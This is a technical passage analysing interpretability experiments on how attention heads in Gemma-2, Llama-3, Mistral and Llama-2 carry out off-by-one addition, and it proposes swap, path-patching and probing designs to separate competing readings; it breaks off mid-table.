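H25.13 seems to specialise in writing the ±2 functions, which Ye and colleagues describe as its main role, but it still helps at ±1 by lowering x. This makes its position below all the listed PT heads more puzzling.

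H32.1 and H24.9 lower x whatever the offset. They would help with any rule that changes the answer, including one that subtracts two, and they provide no information about which new answer is correct. On their own, they fit the correlate reading best. But their output could still be a kind of instruction. If the same vector lowers 3 in one prompt and 6 in another, it may mean "not the usual answer", with later layers working out what the usual answer is. H24.9 has seventeen layers above it that could do this.

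### One vector or ten

What the grids imply depends on which vectors Ye and colleagues added, and their paper doesn't make this clear. They may have averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the same vector in all ten rows, or they may have used a different vector in each row, taken from an off-by-one prompt whose true sum was x. Their public code should show which method they used.

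Two details hint that the inserted output is an average, though neither is conclusive. The team calls it a function vector, which in Todd and colleagues' work is an average, and the team used 100 prompts when it adapted the method to PT heads.

Where the output went in matters as well. The team added single heads' outputs at the heads' own layers, but added the sum of all nine to "the final residual stream". This most naturally means the stream after the last layer, although "final" could also refer to the last token position. The possible combinations lead to different conclusions (these are deductions from the architecture):

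| | Later layers can still respond | Only normalisation and unembedding remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector in every row | A diagonal at x + 1 means later layers supplied x, which favours an instruction | A clear diagonal at x + 1 should not appear |
| Separate vector for each x | A diagonal fits both computation and instruction | A diagonal means the vector itself varied with x, which favours computation |

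The top right cell follows from the earlier argument that a fixed vector can't track x without help from later layers. Since the combined grid did show +1, the team can't have added the same vector for every row after the last layer. That leaves two opposite readings of the grid. Either the rows had different vectors, in which case the nine heads together do write something that depends on x, or later layers turned a general signal into x + 1.

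Using a separate vector for each row would still leave some doubt if each vector came from a prompt with the same x as its row. An output of 4 could then come from the 3 in the source prompt or from the 3 in "2=2, 3=". Only a source prompt with a different x from the row's would tell these two explanations apart.

The uncertainty is smaller for single heads, but it remains. If the experiment used one averaged vector, H39.7's diagonal would be evidence that the last two and a half layers can add one to a 3, but if it used separate vectors, H39.7 could have written "4" itself. A researcher with the code could rerun both versions in an afternoon, since the experiment needs only ten short prompts per head.

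### What the short prompt brings with it

The prompt "2=2, 3=" isn't entirely neutral. The digit x − 1 appears in it twice, so it probably has a higher logit than x + 1 before the heads' output is added. The left-hand sides also count upwards, from 2 to 3, so the next number would be 4. If the heads' output only made later layers stop repeating the input, the model could still answer 4 by continuing this sequence.

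Ye and colleagues don't report a version in which the first line is unrelated to x, such as "7=7, 3=", which would be a useful control. The rise in 4 should persist if the heads add the 1, and shrink if they only trigger the continuation of a count that the prompt has already started.

### Normalisation and the logit cap in Gemma-2

Gemma-2 differs from the transformer described at the start in two ways that could affect the grids. The points below are deductions from its design that Ye and colleagues don't discuss.

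The first difference is an extra normalisation. In most transformers, an attention layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs directly to the residual stream. Gemma-2 first divides that sum by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. What reaches the stream from a head is therefore not the head's raw output but

(head output · learned constants) / (size of the whole layer's attention output)

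If the team added raw outputs to the stream, the inserted vectors had the wrong length and, because the constants differ between coordinates, a somewhat wrong direction. The grids would then show only approximately what the heads write in normal use. A fixed vector still wouldn't explain the grids, because the constants are the same for every prompt. The step can change the vector's strength from row to row, but it can't point the vector at 4 in one row and at 7 in another.

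The normalisation before the unembedding matters more, because it can make a fixed vector look like a weak "not x" head. A vector at right angles to the stream and three tenths as long shrinks the old logits by about 4%. If those logits are positive, this may noticeably lower the logit for x − 1 as well as the one for x, because x − 1 appears in the prompt. A vector a tenth as long as the stream shrinks them by only about 0.5%, so the effect is probably minor for one weak head but might matter for the sum of nine.

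The second difference is the logit cap. Gemma-2 passes its final logits through

capped logit = 30 · tanh(raw logit / 30)

which keeps them between −30 and 30. The cap never changes which digit is ahead, but it compresses high logits more than low ones. A small rise in the raw logit appears at a fraction 1 − (capped logit / 30)² of its true size. That is 89% for a digit at 10 but only 56% for a digit at 20. If a vector raised all ten raw logits equally, x would seem to rise less than the others, which again looks like a weak "not x" effect.

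So the final normalisation and the cap can both produce effects that look like the cruder patterns. They are much less able to produce a rise at x + 1, because the normalisation shrinks positive logits and the cap only compresses changes. The evidence for H39.7 is therefore safer than the evidence for H24.9. Inserting the output of unrelated late heads, scaled to the same length, would show how much of the "not x" pattern any vector would produce.

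### The same test in three other models

The team also made grids for the FI heads in Llama-3, Mistral and Llama-2, and again found that different heads contribute different pieces.

In Llama-3, H26.2 raises x + 1 and sometimes x + 2, while H23.13 and H23.15 raise both x − 1 and x + 1. The plots cover numbers from 0 to 29, so the pattern isn't limited to single digits. The simplest correlate would be a general push towards larger numbers, and none of the three heads is described that way. This is evidence against that correlate in Llama-3, the model that performs the task best. But H23.13 and H23.15 can't favour x + 1 over x − 1 by much, because they raise both. Most of that preference must come from H26.2 or from an imbalance in the other two.

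Mistral has a mixture of heads like Gemma-2's. One head raises x − 1 and x + 1, two raise all digits larger than x, and two lower x. Together they come close to x + 1.

In Llama-2, the sum is nearer to x + 2 than to x + 1. Five of its six FI heads lower x, and one of those five also raises all larger numbers. Only H30.3 and H29.16 favour x + 1, and the team had to rescale the plot for H30.3 to make its effect visible. This may mean, as Ye and colleagues suggest, that the heads are not fully formed. The mixture also fits the idea that heads that lower x or raise all larger numbers need a few heads that favour x + 1 to produce the right answer. Those few may be too weak in Llama-2, which would leave the sum too high. If every head carried "add one" for later layers to apply, a sum near x + 2 would be harder to explain.

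### The PT heads also raise x − 1

The PT heads write at the example answers, so the team changed the procedure for them. It averaged their output over the answer tokens of 100 four-example prompts and added the average at the second "2" of "2=2, 3=". Any effect on the final digit must then come through later heads that read from that position.

Individually, H38.7 raises the digits one and two away from x on both sides, while H35.14 raises x + 1 and lowers x − 1. The changes for H38.9, H35.14 and H29.5 are so small that the team plotted them on a scale from −0.02 to 0.02. Together, the eight heads raise x + 1, as the hypothesis predicts, but unexpectedly they also raise x − 1.

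Ye and colleagues attribute this to the change of task and to information lost in the averaging. A simpler possibility, which they don't mention, is ordinary copying. The token that received the vector is itself x − 1, so the logit of x − 1 would rise if the vector made later heads attend more to that position or copy more from it. Using an unrelated digit in the first line would test this too, because if copying is the cause, the unwanted rise should move to that digit.

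The rise in x + 1 is more informative. A PT head's output at an example answer can't contain x, and averaging removes most of what was specific to any one example, so a later part of the model must have combined that output with the 3. This supports the idea that the PT heads send an instruction-like signal to whatever reads their output, but it leaves open whether the FI heads combine that signal with the 3 or pass it on.

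### Month vectors that passed every check

An experiment from August 2026, reported in a forum post, shows how an insertion can seem to succeed with the wrong function. The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B and examples that shift months by k, so with k = 3, March becomes June. For each k from 0 to 11, they extracted a function vector using Todd and colleagues' method.

The original question was whether the twelve vectors form a circle, as the months themselves do in many models. They didn't. To see how much the month names influenced the result, the team also extracted vectors from examples with fewer months: a set of nine, two sets of six and two sets of four. All of these vectors passed three common checks:

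- *Behaviour.* The model could do the task from the examples alone. Even for the hardest shift, accuracy was at least 0.38, compared with about 0.08 without examples.
- *Stability.* Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction).
- *Causal effect.* Adding the vectors to prompts without examples roughly tripled accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26. Even the worst vector made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely.

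Yet many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever k was, instead of shifting the month by k. This wasn't visible in the average because a neighbouring month is the correct answer when k is 1 or 11, and close to it when k is 0. If a set of vectors got only those three of the twelve shifts right, its accuracy would be 3/12 = 0.25, almost exactly the reported figure (the calculation is not from the post).

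To expose the error, the team used a margin:

margin = (share of answers that are k months on) − (share of answers that are adjacent months)

A margin of +1 means the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. The team left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the two functions are hard to tell apart, and averaged over the other nine.

| Months in the examples | Different months per prompt | Accuracy from examples, hardest shift | Margin after insertion |
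|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With the September-to-December vectors, 95% of the answers were neighbours, split almost evenly between the month before and the month after. When the question used one of those four months, the margin was exactly −1. The vectors therefore failed completely even on the inputs they came from, so unfamiliar months can't explain the failure. None of the 672 settings the team tried for the layer and strength of the insertion gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

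The team attributes the faulty vectors to a lack of variety in the examples. Every prompt had the same number of examples, but those from smaller sets repeated the same few months. Smaller sets made the task easier for the model and the vectors more stable, so the faulty vectors did better on two of the three checks. One suggested explanation is that a few repeated examples don't fully specify the task, so the vector becomes a blend of two familiar tasks, "next" and "previous". But the model still shifted by the right k, even for months that weren't in the examples, so it must have used information from the examples that the vector didn't capture.

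The design doesn't fully isolate variety within a prompt, because the smaller sets also cover fewer months overall. Prompts that each repeat three months, with a different three drawn from all twelve each time, would separate the two effects. The study also covers only one model and one family of tasks, and its conclusions rest on one extraction method, because Hendel and colleagues' method gave negative margins even with all twelve months. It is a forum post and hasn't been peer reviewed, although the team has released its code. Still, one clear case is enough to show that the three checks can fail to detect a wrong function.

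The post also compares its vectors with random ones and with real vectors whose k labels were shuffled. The two resulting thresholds for a meaningful effect agreed on most tests, but the random threshold was about 150 times too low on two tests and 100 times too high on another. A control for the FI grids should therefore use real head outputs, such as those from prompts with a different offset, as well as random vectors.

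### Scoring +1 against its neighbours

The same confusion could affect off-by-one addition, where the month team's margin doesn't work as it stands. When k is 1, the correct answer is itself a neighbour of x. An instruction to add k, a fixed signal for "next digit" and a vague signal for "a digit beside x" all raise x + 1:

| What the vector does | k = −1 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add k | x − 1 | x + 1 | x + 2 |
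| Always the next digit | x + 1 | x + 1 | x + 1 |
| Either neighbour | x − 1 and x + 1 | x − 1 and x + 1 | x − 1 and x + 1 |

This is a realistic possibility, because heads that raise both neighbours appear in Llama-3, in Mistral and, according to the slides, in Gemma-2. For k = 1, a modified margin could subtract the change in the logit of x − 1 from the change in the logit of x + 1. The result would be about zero for a pure neighbour signal and well above zero for a real +1. In the caption count for Gemma-2, x + 1 has +3 and x − 1 has −3, so the nine heads together look like much more than a neighbour signal. A similar count for Llama-3 gives 3 and 2, which is far less reassuring, though counts don't measure strength.

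This modified margin still can't detect a fixed "next digit" signal. Detecting one requires changing the offset, and k = 2 separates all three functions. The score would be the change at x + 2 minus the larger of the changes at x − 1 and x + 1. Ye and colleagues already have the necessary grids for Gemma-2, with offsets of 2 and −2 for all nine heads and their sum, but they describe the results only in general terms. The sum may well score above zero, since H25.13 specialises in ±2 and H39.7 also changes with k. A positive score would rule out the neighbour and next-digit signals, but not a push towards larger digits that grows with k.

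The variety of the examples may also matter. If the team drew single-digit questions evenly from all the pairs that fit, a prompt with four examples would contain about 3.2 different true sums on average, and one with sixteen about 6.9. These figures are calculated rather than reported. The first is close to the 3.0 different months per prompt that gave the worst month vectors, and the second to the 7.1 that gave good ones. The comparison is loose, because four examples with few repeats differ from a longer list that keeps repeating three months, but it is a reason to extract the FI outputs from prompts with many different sums and to report how many there were.

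Llama-3 would be the best model for this test. It handles numbers up to 999, so an offset of 5 puts the correct answer well away from both neighbours, and few rows have answers above the limit. Its accuracy falls as the offset grows, so the test should extract vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly.

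## Swapping head outputs between prompts and following them through later layers

When researchers add the heads' output to a short prompt such as "2=2, 3=", that output may come from a question with the same sum, so it is unclear which prompt supplied x. A swap can avoid this. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, stores the FI heads' output at the final "=", and uses it to replace the same heads' output on a receiving prompt. If the prompts differ in the sum x, the offset k, or both, the digit that becomes more likely shows which of these the heads carried.

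### Varying the sum and the offset separately

Suppose the receiving prompt has +1 examples and the question "3+3=", so its own answer is 7. Three donor prompts are enough to distinguish the main interpretations. The design and its predictions are deductions and do not come from a published study.

| Donor prompt | Computation | Instruction | "Not x" | Push towards larger digits that grows with k |
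|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1+1=" with +1 examples | Raises 3 | No change, 7 stays ahead | Lowers 2, so 6 recovers | No change |
| "3+3=" with +2 examples | Raises 8 | Raises 8 | No change | Larger digits gain |
| "1+1=" with +2 examples | Raises 4 | Raises 8 | Lowers 2, so 6 recovers | Larger digits gain |

Swapping in head outputs from the second donor can't distinguish computation from instruction, because its sum equals the receiving prompt's. It only shows whether the heads carry k at all. The first donor is the most useful because it changes only x.

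A head that finds an example with the same true sum and copies its answer would write 3, 8 and 4 for the three donors, just as the computation reading predicts, so the examples must contain no sums of 2 or 6. A head that copies all example answers equally would change nothing with the first donor, if the examples are the same, and would raise the answers in the +2 examples with the other two. The example answers should not include 3, 4, 7 or 8, so that this effect can be distinguished from the other predictions.

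Few single-digit addition questions can meet all these conditions. If the prompts use the same example questions with both offsets, only questions with a true sum of 0 or 4 do. Llama-3 would again be the better model because of its wider range.

Another drawback of Gemma-2 is that, according to Ye and colleagues, it answers only 46% of off-by-two prompts correctly when given sixteen examples. The +2 donors should therefore be prompts that the model answers correctly, because otherwise the heads may not be carrying a +2.

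### Why the top answer isn't enough

The zero ablation showed that the rest of Gemma-2 predicts 6 when the FI heads write nothing. A donor's output may therefore raise the logit of the donor's answer without lifting it above that of 6. Suppose that without the heads the logits are 10 for 6, 9 for 7 and 4 for 3, and that the heads compute x + k and add 3 to the logit of the result. With their own output, 7 has the highest logit, at 12. With the output from "1+1=", the logit of 3 rises to 7, but 6 still has the highest, at 10.

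The model would then answer 6, as it would if the heads had only been lowering the true sum. The logit for 3 distinguishes the two cases, because it rises by three points in the first and doesn't change in the second.

Logits also allow a stricter check. Let g(x, k) be the direct effect of the heads' output on the ten digit logits when the prompt has sum x and offset k. Then calculate, for each digit,

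I = g(2, 2) − g(2, 1) − g(6, 2) + g(6, 1)

If the heads write the sum of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on k, the parts cancel and I is zero for every digit. This holds for a pure instruction, for "not x", for a push towards larger digits, and for the broad peak plus slope that can imitate x + k. If the heads write a sharp peak at x + k, I is positive at 4 and 7 and negative at 3 and 8. A large I of this shape therefore means that x and k have been combined by the time the heads write, either in the heads or in something they read from.

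No one seems to have published a swap of this kind on the FI heads. The closest experiment is the matched ablation, which swaps in the heads' outputs from a donor prompt with the same question and an offset of 0.

### A precedent in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a similar design on the name task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced path patching. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and stop later heads from copying that name. They could do this by passing on either the name itself or where it first occurred. In normal prompts the two signals always agree.

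The team built six sets of donor prompts in which the signals varied separately, swapped in the outputs of the four heads, and let the rest of the model respond. The table gives the lead of the correct name afterwards:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the lead by between 4.4 and 4.9, whatever the name signal. The team summarised the results as

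lead ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the normal lead. So these heads mostly pass on a location, and later heads use it to choose a name. In the terms used here, they carry an instruction. Ordinary prompts could not have shown this, just as prompts with a fixed offset of +1 cannot show whether the FI heads carry x + 1 or only the 1.

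### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Swaps like these, also called interchange interventions, are the standard way to test a causal abstraction. The researcher performs the same swap in the network and in a candidate algorithm, such as "H = k, and the answer is x + H". In the algorithm, the swap replaces H with its value from the donor prompt. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

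A high score is weak evidence for an algorithm if a competing algorithm makes the same predictions on the chosen pairs. For example, when donor and receiver always share the same x, "H = x + k" and "H = k" get identical scores. A fair report would give a separate score for the pairs on which the competing algorithms disagree.

Causal scrubbing is a related but more demanding test. The researcher states which information each component is supposed to use, then replaces everything else with activations from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

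The same swap could be tried on the FI heads, though this too is a proposal and not a published experiment. If only k matters in their output (the instruction reading), then output from any prompt with +1 examples should work, whatever its question, and Gemma-2 should still answer x + 1 about 86% of the time. If only x + k matters (the computation reading), output from "2+3=" with +2 examples should work on "3+3=" with +1 examples, because both answers are 7. Under the instruction reading, that swap would change the answer to 8. The computation reading predicts no change for this pair, so even a weak effect would count against it.

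Ordinary induction heads show how demanding scrubbing can be. Researchers applied it to a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, on text where repeating an earlier sequence was likely to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the model's prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads were worth 0.053. The researchers then split the usual account of these heads into three claims and scrubbed whatever each claim left out:

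| Claim | Share of the 0.053 that survived |
|---|---|
| The query depends only on the current token | 51% |
| The key depends only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| The value depends only on the attended token | 90% |
| All three together | 35% |

The account was more incomplete than false. The heads also used the last few tokens before a match and relied on first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the same token. A version that included both recovered 86%.

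Ye and colleagues' account of off-by-one addition borrows its structure from induction heads, and apparently no one has tested it with causal scrubbing. Its faithfulness of 78.4% comes from a looser test, which knocks out whole heads but lets the remaining ones take any input from each other and from the MLP layers. A claim that FI heads read only the PT heads' record of a mismatch, or only that record and the provisional 6, could score much lower under causal scrubbing.

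### Holding the later layers fixed

A swap shows which digit's logit rises but not which component raised it, so the researcher can run each swap twice. The first run measures the direct effect by holding every later head, MLP layer and normalisation factor at its value from the unaltered receiving prompt, so that the donor's output can reach the logits only directly through the residual stream. The second run measures the total effect by letting the later layers recompute their outputs after the swap. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

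An effect that appears only in the second run favours the instruction reading, because the later layers must be doing something with what the heads wrote. It isn't conclusive, though. The heads could also have written a finished answer in a form that the unembedding can't read, and the later layers might only translate it into logits. Combining the two controls distinguishes these cases. With x₁ and k₁ for the donor and x₂ for the receiving prompt, and x₁ different from x₂:

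| | Rise at x₁ + k₁ | Rise at x₂ + k₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers fixed | The heads wrote the answer in a readable form | A general push has shifted the existing scores |
| Only when later layers respond | The heads wrote the answer, and later layers translated it | The heads wrote an instruction, and later layers carried it out |

The researcher can also let the later layers respond a few at a time. After H39.7 and H39.12 write, Gemma-2 has three MLP layers (39, 40 and 41) and two attention layers (40 and 41) left. If the rise at x₂ + k₁ appears as soon as MLP layer 39 can respond, that layer probably does the addition. If it appears only when the heads in layers 40 and 41 can respond, the consolidation heads do more than weigh two finished answers.

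Swapping all the FI heads together would be best, because H39.7 is seven layers after H32.1 and may read its output. Swapping only H32.1 could mean that part of the measured effect comes from H39.7 responding to a mismatch between the two prompts.

### What the −27% for H39.7 measures

Path patching is supposed to isolate direct effects, but the original method counts a path as direct if it goes through the residual stream and MLP layers without going through other attention heads. Wang and colleagues freeze every head except the sender and recompute all MLP layers and normalisation steps. H39.7's r of −27% could therefore include the effects of later MLP layers, so it doesn't establish that the head itself favours 7 over 6.

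If Ye and colleagues did the same, three MLP layers could respond to the change in H39.7's output before it reached the logits. The −27% would then include both the direct effect of the head's output and the effect of those layers' response to it. The head could score just as well by writing a signal that makes later layers add one as by writing the finished answer, 7. Their paper describes the patched activations as travelling to the target but doesn't say whether the MLP layers in between stay frozen. The released code should show whether they do.

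The uncertainty is greater for earlier heads because more MLP layers lie between them and the logits: six for H36.7, ten for the two FI heads in layer 32, and seventeen for H25.13. These MLP layers could therefore account for most of the heads' scores, even if path patching excluded every other head.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* defines "direct effect" more narrowly, as how much a component itself raises the answer's logit, and counts anything a later MLP layer does with the component's output as indirect. The same effect could easily be calculated for H39.7 by taking the difference between the head's outputs with raised and with correct examples, applying Gemma-2's normalisation with the factors held fixed, multiplying by the unembedding, and comparing 6 with 7. A result near −27% would mean that the head's output separates the two digits without the later MLP layers,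 while a result near zero would mean that those layers separate them.

Even the first result would show only that the head's effect does not depend on later layers. It would not prove that the head computes x + 1, because the base and contrast prompts share the same x.

### Layer-by-layer logits and MLP patching

The logit lens shows roughly where the answer changes. The curves for correct and raised examples separate after about layer 25, and the lead of 6 over 7 falls sharply after layer 38. The fall therefore happens across layer 39, which contains H39.7 and H39.12 but also an MLP that takes their output as input. Reading the logits between the attention heads and the MLP would separate their contributions.

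The early divergence is harder to interpret. The lens detects only what the unembedding can read, so an instruction could sit in the residual stream for many layers without affecting the curves. The curves separate after layer 25, so some of the signal reaches the digits well before H39.7 writes. This might come from the partial contributions of H25.13 and the layer 32 heads, or from MLP layers starting to act on those contributions.

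The four kinds of prompt from the swap design would make the lens more informative without any intervention. The researcher could calculate I for each component from the stream at the final "=" on the four unaltered prompts, using logits that hold the normalisation fixed. The first component at which I becomes large is a good candidate for the place where x and k combine. If that is the attention half of layer 39, the heads there may be combining them, unless something they read has already done so, but if it is the MLP half, they aren't. This proposal is also untested, and it would show only where the combination becomes readable as digits.

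Early in their work, Ye and colleagues patched whole layers, including MLP layers, at single positions and let everything afterwards respond. Among the attention layers, 32, 36 and 39 stood out at the final "=", and 35 and 38 at the example answers. Path patching later identified several FI and PT heads in these layers, so both methods place the important attention in similar layers.

The team's evidence that MLP layers matter at certain positions comes from the same experiment, but these layers could matter under every reading. If H39.7 writes a finished 7, the MLP layer above it receives a different input on the two prompts and may amplify the 7. If H39.7 writes "one more", the layer may do the adding. In both cases, restoring the layer's output from the base prompt would push the answer back towards 6.

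Removing single MLP layers would probably not help either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could mostly still do the name task with any one MLP layer removed except the first, but not with all the later ones removed together. In Gemma-2, removing several late MLP layers could also damage the ordinary sum. Holding them at their normal values during a swap is less disruptive, because the 6 stays intact.

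### How the consolidation heads push back

The combined output of the four consolidation heads favours x over x + 1 on short prompts. In Ye and colleagues' tests, three of the heads (H41.4, H40.11 and H40.12) lowered answers other than x, but the fourth, H41.5, raised them.

The team says it has only a limited understanding of what these heads do and why they exist, but it sees a connection to a wider pattern of components that work against a model's answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, which would reduce the training loss from confident mistakes.

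If the consolidation heads behave the same way during off-by-one addition, the sign of the indirect effect should help distinguish the two readings, even if both runs raise the expected digit. Under the computation reading, output from "1+1=" raises 3 on the receiving prompt, and the consolidation heads should then lower 3 because it isn't the provisional 6, making the total effect on 3 smaller than the direct effect. Under the instruction reading, the total effect on x₂ + k₁ should be much larger than the direct effect.

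The architecture suggests that the consolidation heads are unlikely to carry out an instruction by themselves. They attend mainly to their own position and to the marker that starts the prompt. If its attention weights stay the same, such a head multiplies the normalised stream at its position by a fixed matrix, so its outputs for a 6 and for "one more" add up. That can shift the scores towards larger digits, but it can't move a sharp peak from 6 to 7. Moving the peak requires x and k to interact, which the non-linear step in an MLP layer makes possible. A consolidation head could do it only if the split of its attention between its own position and the start marker changed with the prompt.

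### How models divide the work in ordinary addition

Research on ordinary sums gives some idea of which components are likely to do the adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, assigns it almost entirely to MLP layers:

1. Heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers, a and b, to the final position.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a + b, perhaps with a little help from heads.
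3. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads turn a + b into logits.

Comparing direct and total effects shows that the early MLP layers act mostly through later components, while those from layer 19 on affect the logits more directly. Up to layer 18, a model containing only a + b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well. Restoring 11 of the 28 MLP layers was enough to produce 95% of the effect of restoring all of them.

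Of the 20 heads that mattered most, eleven carried a and b, five carried a + b, and four carried a mixture. Only the four mixed heads could have taken part in the addition. Other research disagrees about the method but also places the arithmetic in MLP layers. Ye and colleagues cite such findings as their reason to suspect that MLP layers perform the +1.

The FI heads only partly match either of GPT-J's main groups of heads. They are at a similar depth to the five a + b heads, four of which are in layers 24 to 26 and write to the logits. But the a + b heads attend to the final token, where earlier MLP layers have already written the sum, while the FI heads attend to the example answers. In this respect they are more like the eleven heads that fetch a and b for later MLP layers to combine. If the comparison holds, the FI heads fetch k and the last MLP layers add it to x.

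The main objection is that Gemma-2 has only three MLP layers after H39.7, whereas GPT-J used five to build a sum and several more to write it out. But adding a small offset to a finished sum may be easier than adding two arbitrary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also warn against assuming that all models add in the same way. They single out Gemma-2 9B, which splits numbers into digits and must need extra steps to recombine them. That difference matters less for single-digit sums.

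The way models represent numbers suggests another way to test whether the heads compute x + 1 or only a correlate of it. "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for a number combines a position on a line with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A fixed vector could add one on the line, where the step from x to x + 1 is the same for every x, but not on a circle, where the direction of the step depends on x.

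On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the step from 6 to 7 points in the opposite direction to the step from 1 to 2. Adding the 6-to-7 vector to the position of 1 gives a point at about 10 degrees, which is closer to the digit 0 than to 1 or 2. A fixed "add one" vector therefore fails on the circle unless a later layer adapts it to x.

Sums that are five apart are therefore particularly good for a swap, if Gemma-2 or Llama-3 has such a circle at the final "=". The calculation is an illustration, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested neither model. If the FI heads write the step on the circle themselves, their output from a question with a sum of 1 should push a 6 towards 5. If they write an instruction that later layers adapt, the same output should still push the 6 towards 7.

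## Probing the heads' output for the sum, the offset and the answer

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It tests what the heads' output contains, whereas swaps test what the rest of the model does with that output. To probe H39.7, a researcher would run Gemma-2 on a few thousand prompts, record the head's output h at the final "=" on each, and train the classifier to predict a label such as x + k from h. Most researchers use linear probes, which give each digit y the score w_y · h + b_y and pick the highest-scoring digit.

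Ye and colleagues do not report training any probes on the FI heads. The closest published evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' study of the simpler add-k task.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe can predict x + k from the head's output on new prompts, the output contains this information, but later layers may not use it. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from GPT-2 XL in which some activations closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions, even in tasks that used the concept.

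Researchers have three main ways to make probes more informative. The first is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a fixed random label and trained the probe on these labels as well as on the real ones. A probe that does equally well on both may only have memorised each word's label. Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that to measure how much information is present, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, even if it is also good at memorising.

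The second safeguard is to hold out some combinations of true sum and offset when training the probe. A probe that wasn't trained on a true sum of 6 with an offset of 1 can't have memorised the answer to that combination.

The third method is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) did this by deleting the directions that linear probes relied on, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model used a property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that this kind of removal is unreliable, because probes also pick up features that only correlate with the property. That would be a problem for off-by-one addition, because x and x + k are close when k is small. Deleting whatever predicts the answer would also delete much of what predicts the true sum.

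### With one offset, x + 1 is x with new labels

Two features of this task can make a probe misleading even with these controls. The derivations here and the design that follows are deductions, not published results.

When k is always 1, x and x + 1 carry the same information, so relabelling the weight vectors of a probe for the true sum (6 becomes 7, and so on) turns it into a probe for x + 1 with exactly the same accuracy. For a probe that predicts a number instead of a class, adding 1 to the constant term does the same.

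The control task can't show whether the head writes the sum, the answer or both. If the researcher gives each true sum its own random digit, the labels rename x just as x + 1 does, so the probe will learn them equally well. Its accuracy on x + 1 would never exceed its accuracy on the control.

### With several offsets, the probe can do the addition

Varying k removes this problem but creates another. Suppose the head's output contains x along one direction and k along another, and nothing has combined them. A probe could give each digit y the score

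s(y) = −(y − x)² + 2ky = −y² + 2y·x + 2y·k − x²

This is the same sum of a peak and a slope as in the earlier calculation, so it is highest at y = x + k. The last term is the same for every digit. A linear probe can compute the rest, which for each y is a constant plus fixed multiples of x and k. When x is 6 and k is 1, the digits 6, 7 and 8 score 12, 13 and 12. When x is 9 and k is −2, they score −33, −32 and −33. The probe picks 7 both times, but it does the addition itself.

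Held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this, because the formula works for any x and k. A control task that assigns a random digit to each pair of x and k could even mislead a researcher into concluding that the head has computed the answer. The probe can't read most such labellings from two separate directions, so the real task looks far easier than the control.

This trick depends on how the model represents numbers. The authors of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* compare addition in GPT-J to going from cos(a) and cos(b) to cos(a + b). That step requires multiplication:

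cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

A linear probe can't multiply, so it would have more trouble combining x and k if the head stored them only on circles. But GPT-J also represents numbers along a line, which is enough for a linear probe to combine them. Ye and colleagues list circular number codes among the complications in their analysis.

### A crossed design

A better design tests whether the output contains anything about the answer beyond what separate codes for the true sum x and the offset k can explain. It combines sums from 0 to 9 with offsets of −2, −1, 1 and 2, which gives 34 pairs with single-digit answers. Four of them give 7: (5, +2), (6, +1), (8, −1) and (9, −2).

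The researcher then fits the head's output in two ways:

- separate fit: h(x, k) ≈ m + a(x) + b(k)
- answer fit: h(x, k) ≈ m + a(x) + b(k) + c(x + k)

Here m is a constant vector, a assigns a vector to each value of x, b to each value of k, and c to each value of x + k. To test the fits, the researcher leaves out one pair, such as (6, +1), and predicts its output from the others. The vector for x = 6 comes from prompts with other offsets, the vector for k = 1 from prompts with other sums, and the vector for the answer 7 from the other three pairs with that answer. The researcher repeats this for all 34 pairs and compares the prediction errors.

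If the answer fit predicts the held-out outputs better, x and k have been combined by the time the head writes. The researcher can test whether the extra vectors alone explain the improvement by assigning the pairs to answers at random and fitting again.

The comparison can't identify a head that represents the answer as a position on a line. Such a head outputs (x + k)·v for some fixed vector v, which equals x·v + k·v, so the separate fit already captures it. The researcher should therefore also check whether raising x by one changes the output by the same vector as raising k by one. If so, the head has written x + k on a line, and its outputs for the four pairs that give 7 will coincide.

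The readings predict the following:

| What the heads write | Separate fit | Gain from the answer fit | Outputs for the four pairs that give 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer (computation) | Incomplete, unless the answer is on a line | Yes, unless the answer is on a line | Nearly identical |
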